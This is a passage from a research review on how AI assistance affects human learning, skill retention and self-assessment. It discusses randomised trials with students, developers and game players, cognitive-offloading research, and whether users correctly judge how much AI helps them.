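Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a longer period, analysing 3.2 million student records from ALEKS, a maths learning platform from the publisher McGraw Hill, where four of the five researchers work. Because the records don't show who used AI, the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and have the answer in seconds, but a graph problem on ALEKS requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. If students had sped up for a general reason, such as an easier course or a better website, they should have sped up on both.

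Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a college placement test on the same platform, students also got faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

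To see what students had retained, Rismanchian and colleagues used extra questions that the platform assigns at random in supervised placement tests. Across 6,698 answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% fall would take a 60% success rate to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A change in teaching would not easily explain why students got worse at word problems under supervision and much better at them without it.

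This is good evidence that AI has changed how students study, and fair evidence that they learn less as a result. It isn't evidence that anyone lost a skill, because each quarter's test-takers were mostly different people and the decline is between one year's students and the next. The study-time records and the supervised answers also come from separate datasets, and the analysis doesn't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later got the questions wrong. All the data come from the platform's logs, which don't record whether students thought the time saved was worth it.

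### When people do as well or better

Students who learn with AI don't always do worse without it. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test unaided. On average, the AI groups scored 0.19 SD higher, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That puts the average student who learned with AI above about 58% of the control group.

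The table lists the 14 experiments from largest to smallest. Positive numbers mean that the AI group did better on the unaided test.

| Subject and learners | People | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, school, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | +0.26 |
| Maths, high school, Turkey | 839 | −0.19 plain chatbot; −0.01 tutor |
| English, secondary school, Nigeria | 759 | +0.24 and +0.21 on two tests |
| Esperanto, university, UK | 572 | +0.04 free use; −0.12 with written guidance |
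| Physics, high school, China | 349 | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| Microeconomics, university, Germany | 334 | +0.34 free use; +0.13 after ten minutes' reading |
| Java programming, university, Germany | 275 | −0.01 ChatGPT; −0.07 tutor |
| Operating skills, dental students, China | 187 | +0.67 |
| Python programming, university, Germany | 176 | +0.25 and +0.42 in two experiments |
| Orthopaedics, medical students, China | 110 | +0.40 |
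| Construction engineering, undergraduates | 95 | +0.09 free use; +0.86 structured prompts |
| Children's heart disease, medical interns, China | 77 | −0.07 |
| Radiation biology, dental students, Cyprus | 70 | +0.52 |
| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | −0.05 at once; +0.41 a week later |

The Turkish trial that dominates discussion of AI and learning is the only one of the 14 with a clearly negative result. But every effect above 0.35 SD comes from an experiment with fewer than 200 people. That pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average may be lower than 0.19 SD.

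Contractor and Reyes included only experiments on students, which excludes Liu's online participants and Shen and Tamkin's developers. Adding those groups would lower the average. All 14 experiments are about learning new material, so the pooled average is weak evidence about whether an experienced programmer or doctor will keep an old skill.

Even where AI did no harm, people's performance with it could be a poor guide to what they had learned. The young Python programmers did 1.67 SD better than the control group while they had AI, but did no better on the test immediately afterwards.

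Some workers also seem to have kept what they gained. According to Contractor and Reyes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found evidence consistent with learning among customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI tool for drafting. Senior lawyers later did better when working without it, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps lawyers need a senior lawyer's knowledge to see why the AI's draft is good or bad and to learn from it. If so, less experienced people would be less likely to learn this way, even though they have more to learn.

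Law students are a partial exception. Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 of them. One of the four, Daniel Schwarcz, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, even after they lost access to it, which surprised the researchers. But Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other group also had AI, for editing at the end. The trial is therefore evidence about when to use AI, and can't show whether either group did better than it would have without AI.

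All these findings, for both students and workers, are about performance and don't test users' endorsement of AI reliance. In their own experiment, where AI access also raised unaided scores, Contractor and Reyes did ask students what they thought the access had done for them.

### Answers, hints and time spent thinking

A user who believes an unwelcome average result doesn't apply to her may well say that she asks AI to explain things and does the work herself. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group.

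People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this result is weaker support for asking for hints than it looks. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, which had no AI. Neither group used AI, so doing without it can't explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. The people who asked for hints may also have been more motivated.

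In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 participants work out the order of six objects from clues. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some could accept a small penalty to have the AI reveal the positions of one or three objects, and then alone again. The researchers paired each AI user with a non-user who had done about equally well at the start. Heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Light users placed 4.95 correctly, compared with 4.61 for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance.

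"Heavy" and "light" describe behaviour during 20 minutes of an experiment that took about an hour, so the result isn't direct evidence about people who have used AI heavily for years. Only 24 people were heavy users, and matching on early scores doesn't rule out that they were more tired or less interested. The study's randomised comparison was less alarming. People whose AI revealed three objects did about as well afterwards as people with no AI. Those whose AI revealed only one did somewhat worse, but the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance.

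Unlike most of the others, this study asked participants for their opinions. They rated the AI that revealed one object as less helpful than the AI that revealed three (3.44 against 4.00), yet used it on about a fifth of the puzzles. Among people with the three-object AI, initially weaker participants felt more strongly that they had "found a strategy" than initially stronger ones (4.37 against 4.04), although they did worse on the final puzzles. These answers show what participants believed about the tool and their own ability. They come close to an endorsement, but the reported questions did not cover whether relying on the AI had been good for the participants.

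*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment with 124 people that randomised the price of help. People requested help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This is the order one would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. The groups ended up equally accurate, though the cheap-help group was slower.

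The share of time people spent thinking on their own before asking the AI predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. One more minute of solitary thinking, out of 20, went with an estimated 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The study did not randomise thinking time, so this could again reflect motivation. A survey afterwards covered effort, strategy and perceptions of the AI, but the paper's main results do not compare those perceptions with performance, so they do not test users' endorsement of relying on AI.

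A study of Chinese secondary-school students, which Contractor and Reyes cite, is consistent with this. The students who lost marks in exams after using AI were mostly those who had finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students scored just as well.

The most direct way to avoid self-selection is to randomly assign how people use the AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this by steering some learners towards doing more of the work themselves. In four of them, this raised later test scores. A tutor that withheld answers improved scores by 0.18 SD over the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, requiring learners to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 SD, written guidance on how to use the AI added 0.22 SD, and a structured sequence of prompts added 0.78 SD in the small engineering study.

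These gains are relative to other people with AI, so they don't necessarily leave learners better off than they would have been without it. In the Turkish trial, steering only brought students back to the level of the control group. Steering also doesn't always work. German programming students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Esperanto students who got written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn pasted in fewer of the questions, but their exam scores didn't improve.

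## Do people notice how much thinking they hand to AI?

Learners who think for themselves before asking AI seem to keep more of what they practise. To judge their own reliance, users therefore need to know how much of the thinking they still do. They can easily misjudge this, as most participants in *LLMs as Oracles* did. Research on cognitive offloading helps explain how people can hand over more work than they would if they knew the facts.

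### How people decide what to hand over

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder. Typing a question into a chatbot also fits the definition, and people can offload far more kinds of thinking this way. Risko told TIME (2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours", such as analysing information and making decisions.

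On this theory, a person estimates how well she would do a task and how much effort it would take, both alone and with the tool, and then picks the option that looks better. The estimates of her own ability are metacognitive, meaning that they are judgements about her own thinking, and they can be wrong. She will hand over work she would otherwise have kept if she underrates herself or overrates the tool, and she will struggle on without help she needed if she overrates herself.

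*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a memory game in which players earn 10 points for each instruction they remember unaided. They can set reminders instead, but each instruction then earns fewer points, by an amount that changes from round to round. Suppose a player remembers 55% of the instructions alone and 100% with reminders. She averages 5.5 points per instruction alone, so she should turn down reminders when they earn 5 points per instruction and use them when they earn 6. But if she believes she would remember only 45% alone, she expects to average just 4.5 points, so she uses reminders at 5 points and loses an average of half a point per instruction. Because she remembers every instruction with reminders, nothing in the game alerts her to the mistake.

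Players tend to set more reminders than would earn them the most points and to underrate their memories. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, players' predictions of their own performance influenced how often they set reminders but were unrelated to how well they remembered (*r* = −0.01). In another, the researchers gave some players easy practice rounds or described the same performance in flattering terms. These players became more confident and relied less on reminders, although their memories were no better.

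People also set too many reminders for reasons other than misjudging their ability. Players who got both the easy practice and the flattery became overconfident, yet they still set too many. Paying players for good performance reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that people offload partly to avoid mental effort. Habit matters too, since players who had to use reminders in the first half of one experiment tended to keep using them once they could choose.

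"Too many" here means more than the number that would earn the highest score. A player who would gladly give up half a point to avoid straining her memory has made no mistake by her own standards.

### Why offloading is no harm in itself

In one of Gilbert's experiments, people forgot roughly 45% of the instructions when they relied on memory and only about 5% when they used reminders. Offloading can also leave more room for other thinking. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models short-term memory as a limited space in which each stored item leaves less room for others, while setting a reminder takes only a small physical action. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* cites a consistent finding from an experiment by Storm and Stone, in which an old list of words interfered less with learning a new one when people could save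 the old list on a computer.

Some people offload too little. In a study that Gilbert and colleagues describe, adults aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memories. They performed worse than younger adults even when everyone could set reminders, partly because they didn't set enough to make up the difference.

Offloading mental work can also have drawbacks. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* describes a study in which museum visitors remembered objects less well if they had photographed them. That is a loss only if the visitor wanted to remember the object rather than just have a picture of it.

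For AI, the most useful distinction is between skills, which people learn through practice, and basic abilities. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Risko, count algebra and flying a plane as skills, and working memory and attention as basic abilities. Dolan (2026) reports in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* that the team expects skills to decay if people hand them over completely, but thinks basic abilities are more resilient. One of their reasons is that cognitive training mostly improves the task people train on and does little for thinking in general, so a lack of practice may not weaken basic abilities much. This is a plausible inference from older research, but nobody has yet followed people through decades of heavy AI use.

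Cash and colleagues also leave open how long-term AI use affects people's ability to monitor their own thinking. They worry that users may come to remember an AI's ideas as their own and so underestimate how much thinking they handed over. Findings on web searching are mixed. University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a summary of Risko and Gilbert's review, describes studies in which finding facts online led people to overestimate what they knew. In another study it describes, people who could look up answers became more pessimistic about their future performance than people who couldn't.

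### Asking a chatbot for 27 + 56

In May 2026, *The efficiency-gain illusion* reported three experiments on whether people use AI more than they expect, and whether it saves them anything. The experiments involved 2,691 US adults and 24 tasks, all of which people could do alone in under five minutes. The easy ones included adding 27 to 56 and naming the colour you get by mixing white and black.

In the first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot below the answer box. They used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks, said they would prefer to use AI on 33%. The gap was wider for the easy tasks (38% against 20%) than for the harder ones (57% against 46%). On five of the tasks, almost none of the readers chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people doing them used it.

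This evidence that people fail to notice their AI use is weaker than it might seem. The two percentages come from different people, so they can't show that anyone misjudged their own use. The researchers separated the groups so that stating a preference wouldn't affect what people did next. They also asked what people would prefer, and someone who prefers to work alone may still knowingly use a chatbot because it is right there. A single prompt counted as AI use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer they already had.

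In the first experiment, people who used AI were not significantly faster than those who worked alone, and they reported slightly more mental effort (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). But they chose when to use it, and may have used it on the tasks they found hardest. The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work with or without AI. A sample of 600 predicted how long the tasks would take and how hard they would be.

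With random assignment, AI did save effort. The average effort rating was 1.74 with AI and 2.36 without it, a difference of 0.62 points, while the predictors had expected 0.90. They were almost exactly right about the effort of working with AI, but they expected working alone to be harder than it was. In their theory, Risko and Gilbert warn about this kind of error, which makes offloading look more worthwhile than it is. The predictions about time were much less accurate. The predictors expected AI to save nearly a minute per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could have been due to chance.

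So users who say AI makes simple tasks easier are right, though they probably overestimate by how much. The first experiment does not show that AI saves no effort on these tasks.

The third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects these errors. Those who first had to do two tasks with AI went on to use it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% of those who first had to work alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar persistence with reminders. A user might take her frequent use of AI as a sign that it helps her, when she uses it partly because she used it last time. The researchers measured this only within one session, so the effect might fade by the next day.

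None of the three experiments included a question on whether relying on AI was good for participants, so the experiments test only some of the beliefs behind a user's endorsement of that reliance.

### Telling people what they have handed over

If people offload too much because they misjudge themselves, better information should help. Earlier attempts to provide it had given mixed results. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) tried it with people's use of reminders, using an exercise of five practice trials. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried it with people's use of AI, in an online experiment with 704 people in the UK.

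Participants practised on ten fraction problems, seeing the correct answer after each, and then did six new problems alone. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked for it. Of these four, one had only the assistant, one also received feedback on how they were using it, one had a points scheme, and one had both the feedback and the points scheme. Under the points scheme, participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

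The feedback was a short note that a language model wrote after each practice problem, based on the participant's chat. The note described how she had used the assistant, what that meant for her practice, and one thing to notice about her understanding. A bar placed the problem on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The researchers instructed the model not to give advice, praise or blame. It could point out that the participant had read a solution instead of working one out, but it couldn't tell her to do more herself next time.

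| Group | People | Practice problems handed over completely | Unaided test score | Average underestimate of own score, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% | 0.93 |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% | 0.53 |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% | 0.60 |
| AI with points scheme | 138 | 15% | 58% | 0.68 |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% | 0.55 |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback reduced the share of problems people handed over completely to AI by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.0). It also raised their unaided test scores by about the same amount, but this result is less certain (interval −0.1 to 10.7). The increase is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. The points scheme had no reliable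 effect on either outcome. Even with feedback, participants scored only about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI.

About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback alone (38%) as with the plain assistant (39%). But across all the AI groups, people who had just asked for a full answer asked for another on the next problem less often with feedback (56% of the time) than without it (70%).

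Perhaps these people hadn't realised how much they were handing over, and cut back once they saw it. Or they may have felt watched. Even a neutral note can seem disapproving if it appears every time someone asks for an answer. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that got equally frequent notes about something else.

The experiment still comes closer to measuring endorsement on reflection than most questionnaires do. Participants got information about their own reliance, could continue as before, and on average chose to rely on the assistant less. However, the notes described how much practice participants were getting, not how the AI had affected their skill, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants were content with how much help they had taken.

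Before the final test, participants also predicted how many of the six problems they would get right. On average, every group underestimated its score, and the differences between groups could easily be chance (*p* = .219). Feedback therefore changed what people did without detectably improving their predictions. Practising with AI did not leave people overconfident on average, which might have happened if they had mistaken the assistant's work for their own ability. Seeing the correct answer after every problem may have helped to keep their expectations realistic. Individual errors varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems in each group.

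Participants had some insight into their own ability before they began, when they rated their confidence in doing the problems without AI on a five-point scale. Among those who then had the assistant, each extra point of confidence was associated with 68% lower odds of asking for a full answer and 2.4 times the odds of getting a test problem right. The people who relied on the assistant most often tended to have good reason to doubt themselves. This is more encouraging than the result of the memory experiment in which predictions and performance were unrelated.

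### Users who say they have noticed

Some users describe the effects of their reliance without being prompted by a feedback screen. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, published in August 2026, researchers at Microsoft and two universities collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them agreed that they were dependent on AI.

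One programmer in the study noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. A student reported learning less with AI, even though their grades had improved and could have hidden the loss. Another participant suspected that AI was hiding their lack of ability: "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do".

The researchers asked specifically about dependence, which probably encouraged people to look for signs of it, and they didn't test anyone's skills. The accounts therefore show that some users believe they are losing ability, but not how often they are right, or how many of the other 216 participants had lost skills without noticing. Those 216 typically reported using chatbots several times a week rather than several times a day, so some of them may have had less skill loss to notice.

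People can also notice their dependence without disapproving of it. The participants who called themselves dependent had more positive attitudes towards AI than the rest and were keener to use it in their daily lives and jobs. Their median response to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was on the disagree side of a four-point scale. Many apparently thought they depended on AI, but not too much. The existing questionnaires draw heavily on clinical ideas of addiction, with items about distress or being unable to bear losing access, so they may miss people who calmly hand over large parts of their work.

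Workers have also noticed changes. In a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Maier and colleagues cite, knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) reported putting less mental effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. This is direct evidence that people can be aware of thinking less. But the survey is correlational and relies on self-reports, so it can't establish that AI caused the reduction or that the workers had become worse at thinking critically.

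Others doubt that people are so aware. Dolan describes laboratory puzzles in which participants often submitted wrong answers because a chatbot had confidently suggested them, and many did so even when correct answers earned a bonus. Steven Shaw, one of the researchers, suggests that people slip into this "cognitive surrender" without realising it. He may be right, but the wrong answers alone show only that participants trusted the chatbot too much, and some may have deliberately chosen not to check.

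### Why reported effort is not a measure of skill

A programmer may find debugging easier than she did last year because she has become better at it or because her AI assistant now does most of it. She could truthfully report the same drop in effort in either case, and only by testing her without the assistant could we find out which is the cause.

Effort also depends on what a person is trying to do. A lawyer who stops thinking hard about routine emails may be saving her attention for a difficult contract. She would report less effort on the emails, but her legal judgement might be as good as ever or improving.

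In the fractions experiment, higher reported effort did not always mean better performance. People who had practised under the points scheme alone rated the effort of the final test at 8.1 on a nine-point scale and scored 58%, while those who had received only feedback rated it at 7.5 and scored 67%. During practice, people with the plain assistant reported almost the same effort as those with no AI (7.6 for both), even though they handed over nearly a fifth of the problems completely.

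People's impressions sometimes match the outcome. Dolan reports experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which thousands of people learned about a topic from either chatbot summaries or ordinary web searches. Even when both groups had identical facts, those who read the summaries put in less effort and felt less ownership of what they had learned. They also wrote shorter, less factual and less original advice on the topic, which readers found less helpful. On average, then, a weaker sense of ownership went with a weaker grasp of the subject. To find out whether individual users could take that feeling as a warning, researchers would need to check whether the people who felt the least ownership also learned the least.

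## Do users judge correctly what AI does for them?

A few researchers have measured what AI did for people and also asked them what they thought it had done. Comparing the two is the most direct check on the factual beliefs behind an endorsement. A student may approve of her chatbot because she thinks she learns more with it, and a programmer may approve of hers because she thinks it saves time. In the best-known tests of these two beliefs, the students were about right on average and the programmers were wrong.

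### Students who were about right on average

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay. Each session used two computer labs, and the researchers randomly chose one where students could use AI. About 70% of the students in those labs used it. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later the students came back, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without AI.

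Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later, when the control group averaged 50%. The later result is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8 points, but cheating may have inflated the first. More students in the AI group than in the control group admitted using unauthorised help during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody admitted cheating in the second session, and the supervisors saw none.

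After the delayed test, each student estimated how many of the ten questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. The difference between the two estimates is how much the student believed AI access changed, or would have changed, their score. Students with access estimated an average effect of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while students without access estimated 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

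More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so the students without access were not new to it. They thought they had scored about 38%, which was 12 points too low, and that AI would have raised this to about 63%, which was 9 points too high. More than half of their error about how much AI would help therefore came from underrating what they could do alone. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* similarly overestimated the effort of working without AI.

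The students with access were just as pessimistic. They thought they had scored about 37% and would have scored 34% without AI, when the true averages were about 54% and 50%. Both guesses were about 16 points too low, so the errors cancelled and the students' estimate of AI's benefit, about 3 points, was close to the actual 4. Their pessimism may even have helped them estimate that benefit. Students had answered 30% of questions correctly before studying, so someone who thinks she scored 37% can't give AI much credit without implying that she would have learned almost nothing otherwise.

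### Why matching averages don't make each student right

These averages, like any trial's, can't rule out that many students misjudged what AI did for their own scores. One question out of ten is worth 10 points, so no student could have answered 3 points, and an average of 3 has to come from a mixture of answers. If seven students in ten say that AI made no difference and three say that it gained them one question, the average is 3 points. The true average could also be about 3 points if AI had helped three of the seven who said it made no difference and none of the three who said it helped. Those six students would then be wrong about themselves.

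The students' estimates for other people are another reason for caution. Those with AI access thought it had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points, nearly four times the gain they estimated for themselves. The "other students" were largely the same people, so the two estimates should have been much closer if the group had a good general understanding of what AI does for learning.

Of the students who used AI, 88% called it somewhat or very helpful for the task. This is consistent with their modest estimates of its effect on their scores, because a tool can help with an essay or make studying more pleasant without teaching much. Students with access enjoyed the task more, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. They rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the control group rated its own, although they scored higher on the first test. The helpfulness rating is the closest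 this experiment comes to an endorsement, and it should not be read as a claim about learning.

### Students who had AI write for them

The average may also hide a group that AI did not help. A research assistant read the students' chat logs and found that 46 used ChatGPT to explain things or comment on their work, 7 had it do the work for them, and 20 did both. Graders rated the first essays of the 7 who had ChatGPT do the work 1.5 SD above the control group's. A week later, when these students had to write without AI, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. They also scored about 4.5 points below the control group on the delayed test, while the 46 who used ChatGPT for explanations or comments scored about 4.4 points above it.

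If those differences are real, a student who had ChatGPT write her essay and thought this had raised her test score by 3 points would be wrong, because it would have lowered her score. Her mistake would be understandable, because she had handed in a very good essay.

But seven people are far too few to establish this. Their true difference from the control group could be anything from about 19 points worse to 10 points better. They also chose how to use AI, and the seven differed from the others from the start. They already knew more about their topic, and five of them were men, compared with about a quarter of the 46. The size of the group is also uncertain, because a language model that sorted the same logs put 18 students in it.

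Most students knew that this could happen. Contractor and Reyes asked them how AI affects learning in college, and 69% of those who described any effect on learning named both a benefit and a harm. But to apply this to themselves, students also had to remember accurately how they had used AI, and some did not. A week later, 17% of the students with access said they had used AI for drafting, while the logs showed that 29% had.

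According to Maier and colleagues, the Turkish students who did worse in their exam after practising with a plain chatbot did not recognise that their performance had suffered.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known test of whether people can tell how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the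 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that AI had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

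The developers didn't notice the slowdown, even though the measured times came largely from their own reports of how long they had spent on each task. A 19% difference would have been hard to notice, because nobody does the same task twice and the tasks varied so much in length. To find it, the researchers had to combine all 246 tasks and adjust for how hard the developers had expected each one to be.

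This is strong evidence that experienced people can believe AI saves them time when it actually slows them down. It is much weaker evidence of how fast people work with AI now. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI slows developers in other settings, or that later models would slow them in the same one. The developers were working on large projects they already knew extremely well, where AI had less to add, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before.

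### What changed with later tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. When they could use AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include the possibility of no effect.

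METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was likely to save the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

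The speed effect has probably reversed, but there is no comparable new evidence on whether developers have become better judges of it. METR still regards developers' own estimates of large savings as unreliable because of the first trial. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20%, the new estimate of 18% would make them almost exactly right. But they would be right because the tools had improved, and they might be no better at judging the tools than before. The experiment also can't test the beliefs of the people who refused to join it, who were presumably the most certain that AI helps them. One developer from the first trial who hesitated to return explained, "I really like using AI!", which endorses the tools but doesn't estimate the time they save.

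Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much time it saves overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with it. They made these forecasts before learning whether they could use AI for the task, so the outcome can't have influenced them. However, the reanalysis relies on the same incomplete data as the original experiment.

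### Feeling successful after the help has gone

METR's developers judged how fast they were with AI, whereas *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well people thought they had done after losing access to it. Participants played the endings of three games of Othello, a board game won by the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. In the first game, 111 players could consult an AI coach that knew the best move, and another 100 played without it. Both groups then played the other two games alone.

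Players with the AI coach finished the first game with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for those without it. In the games everyone played alone, the AI group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Yet the AI group rated their success in those games higher, at 2.95 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.51 for the other group, a difference of 0.32 SD.

The ratings can't show which group was mistaken, because a feeling of success has no correct value. The simplest explanation is that doing well with the coach left players feeling more capable than they were. But the players without a coach had rated their first game at only 2.01, and that discouraging start may have made them too hard on themselves later. Players were also rating their success in the game, and they could feel successful without believing that the coach had taught them anything.

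Within each group, players' ratings of their own play correlated moderately with their number of discs (0.41 in the AI group and 0.43 in the other). So the coach seems to have raised players' opinion of their play without making them worse at telling a good result from a bad one.

Some players clearly noticed the difference. One first asked the coach "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the first game and rated the success 6 out of 7, then did badly in the next two games and lowered the rating to 1. Another never asked for a move, lost the first game heavily and complained that the coach was "not helpful", but then tied for the best result in the study when playing alone. Li and colleagues chose these players as extreme cases, and nobody knows how either would have played if they had never had the coach. Still, the second player's complaint suggests that users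 can underrate help as well as overrate it.

In the AI group, players who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Players who asked the coach for moves did well at first and worse later, while those who explained their thinking to it did better later. The researchers did not assign players to use the coach in either way, so those who explained their thinking may simply have been better learners. Either way, players who judged their skill by their first game would often have been wrong.

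### Overestimating a score earned with AI

People can also misjudge how well they are doing while they still have the AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 13.0 on average but believed they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without AI.

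Afterwards, participants also guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems alone. If they were about as able as the people in the earlier study, they overestimated their score by 3.5 problems with AI and by about 2 without it. They would then have credited ChatGPT with a gain of 4.9 problems, when the real gain was about 3.5. Much as with the Middlebury students, their belief about the effect of AI was closer to the truth than their belief about their own score, because they overestimated both scores and part of the error cancelled out.

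Participants seem to have trusted ChatGPT too much. They thought it would solve 17.7 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers tested it. Many people apparently took its answers and assumed that nearly all were right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as in their right ones (82). People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

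The model was GPT-4o, from May 2024. A newer model would probably get more of these problems right, so someone who copied its answers and guessed a score of 16.5 might be correct or even too low.

The first study had no control group of its own, and its participants had no particular reason to guess carefully. In a second study, with 452 people, the researchers added a group without AI and promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). People with ChatGPT still overestimated how well they had done.

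Dolan also reports that strong and weak performers with AI overestimated by similar amounts. Without AI, the weakest usually overestimate the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first study's raw scores, however, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by about 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring by 1.7. People who have solved 16 problems out of 20 can't overestimate by more than 4, and random error in the scores also exaggerates such gaps. Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they used a statistical model to allow for both this limit and random error.

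### What might make a belief accurate

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest explanations. The table lists some differences that may matter.

| Who judged | How accurate they were on average | Their experience in the study | When they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
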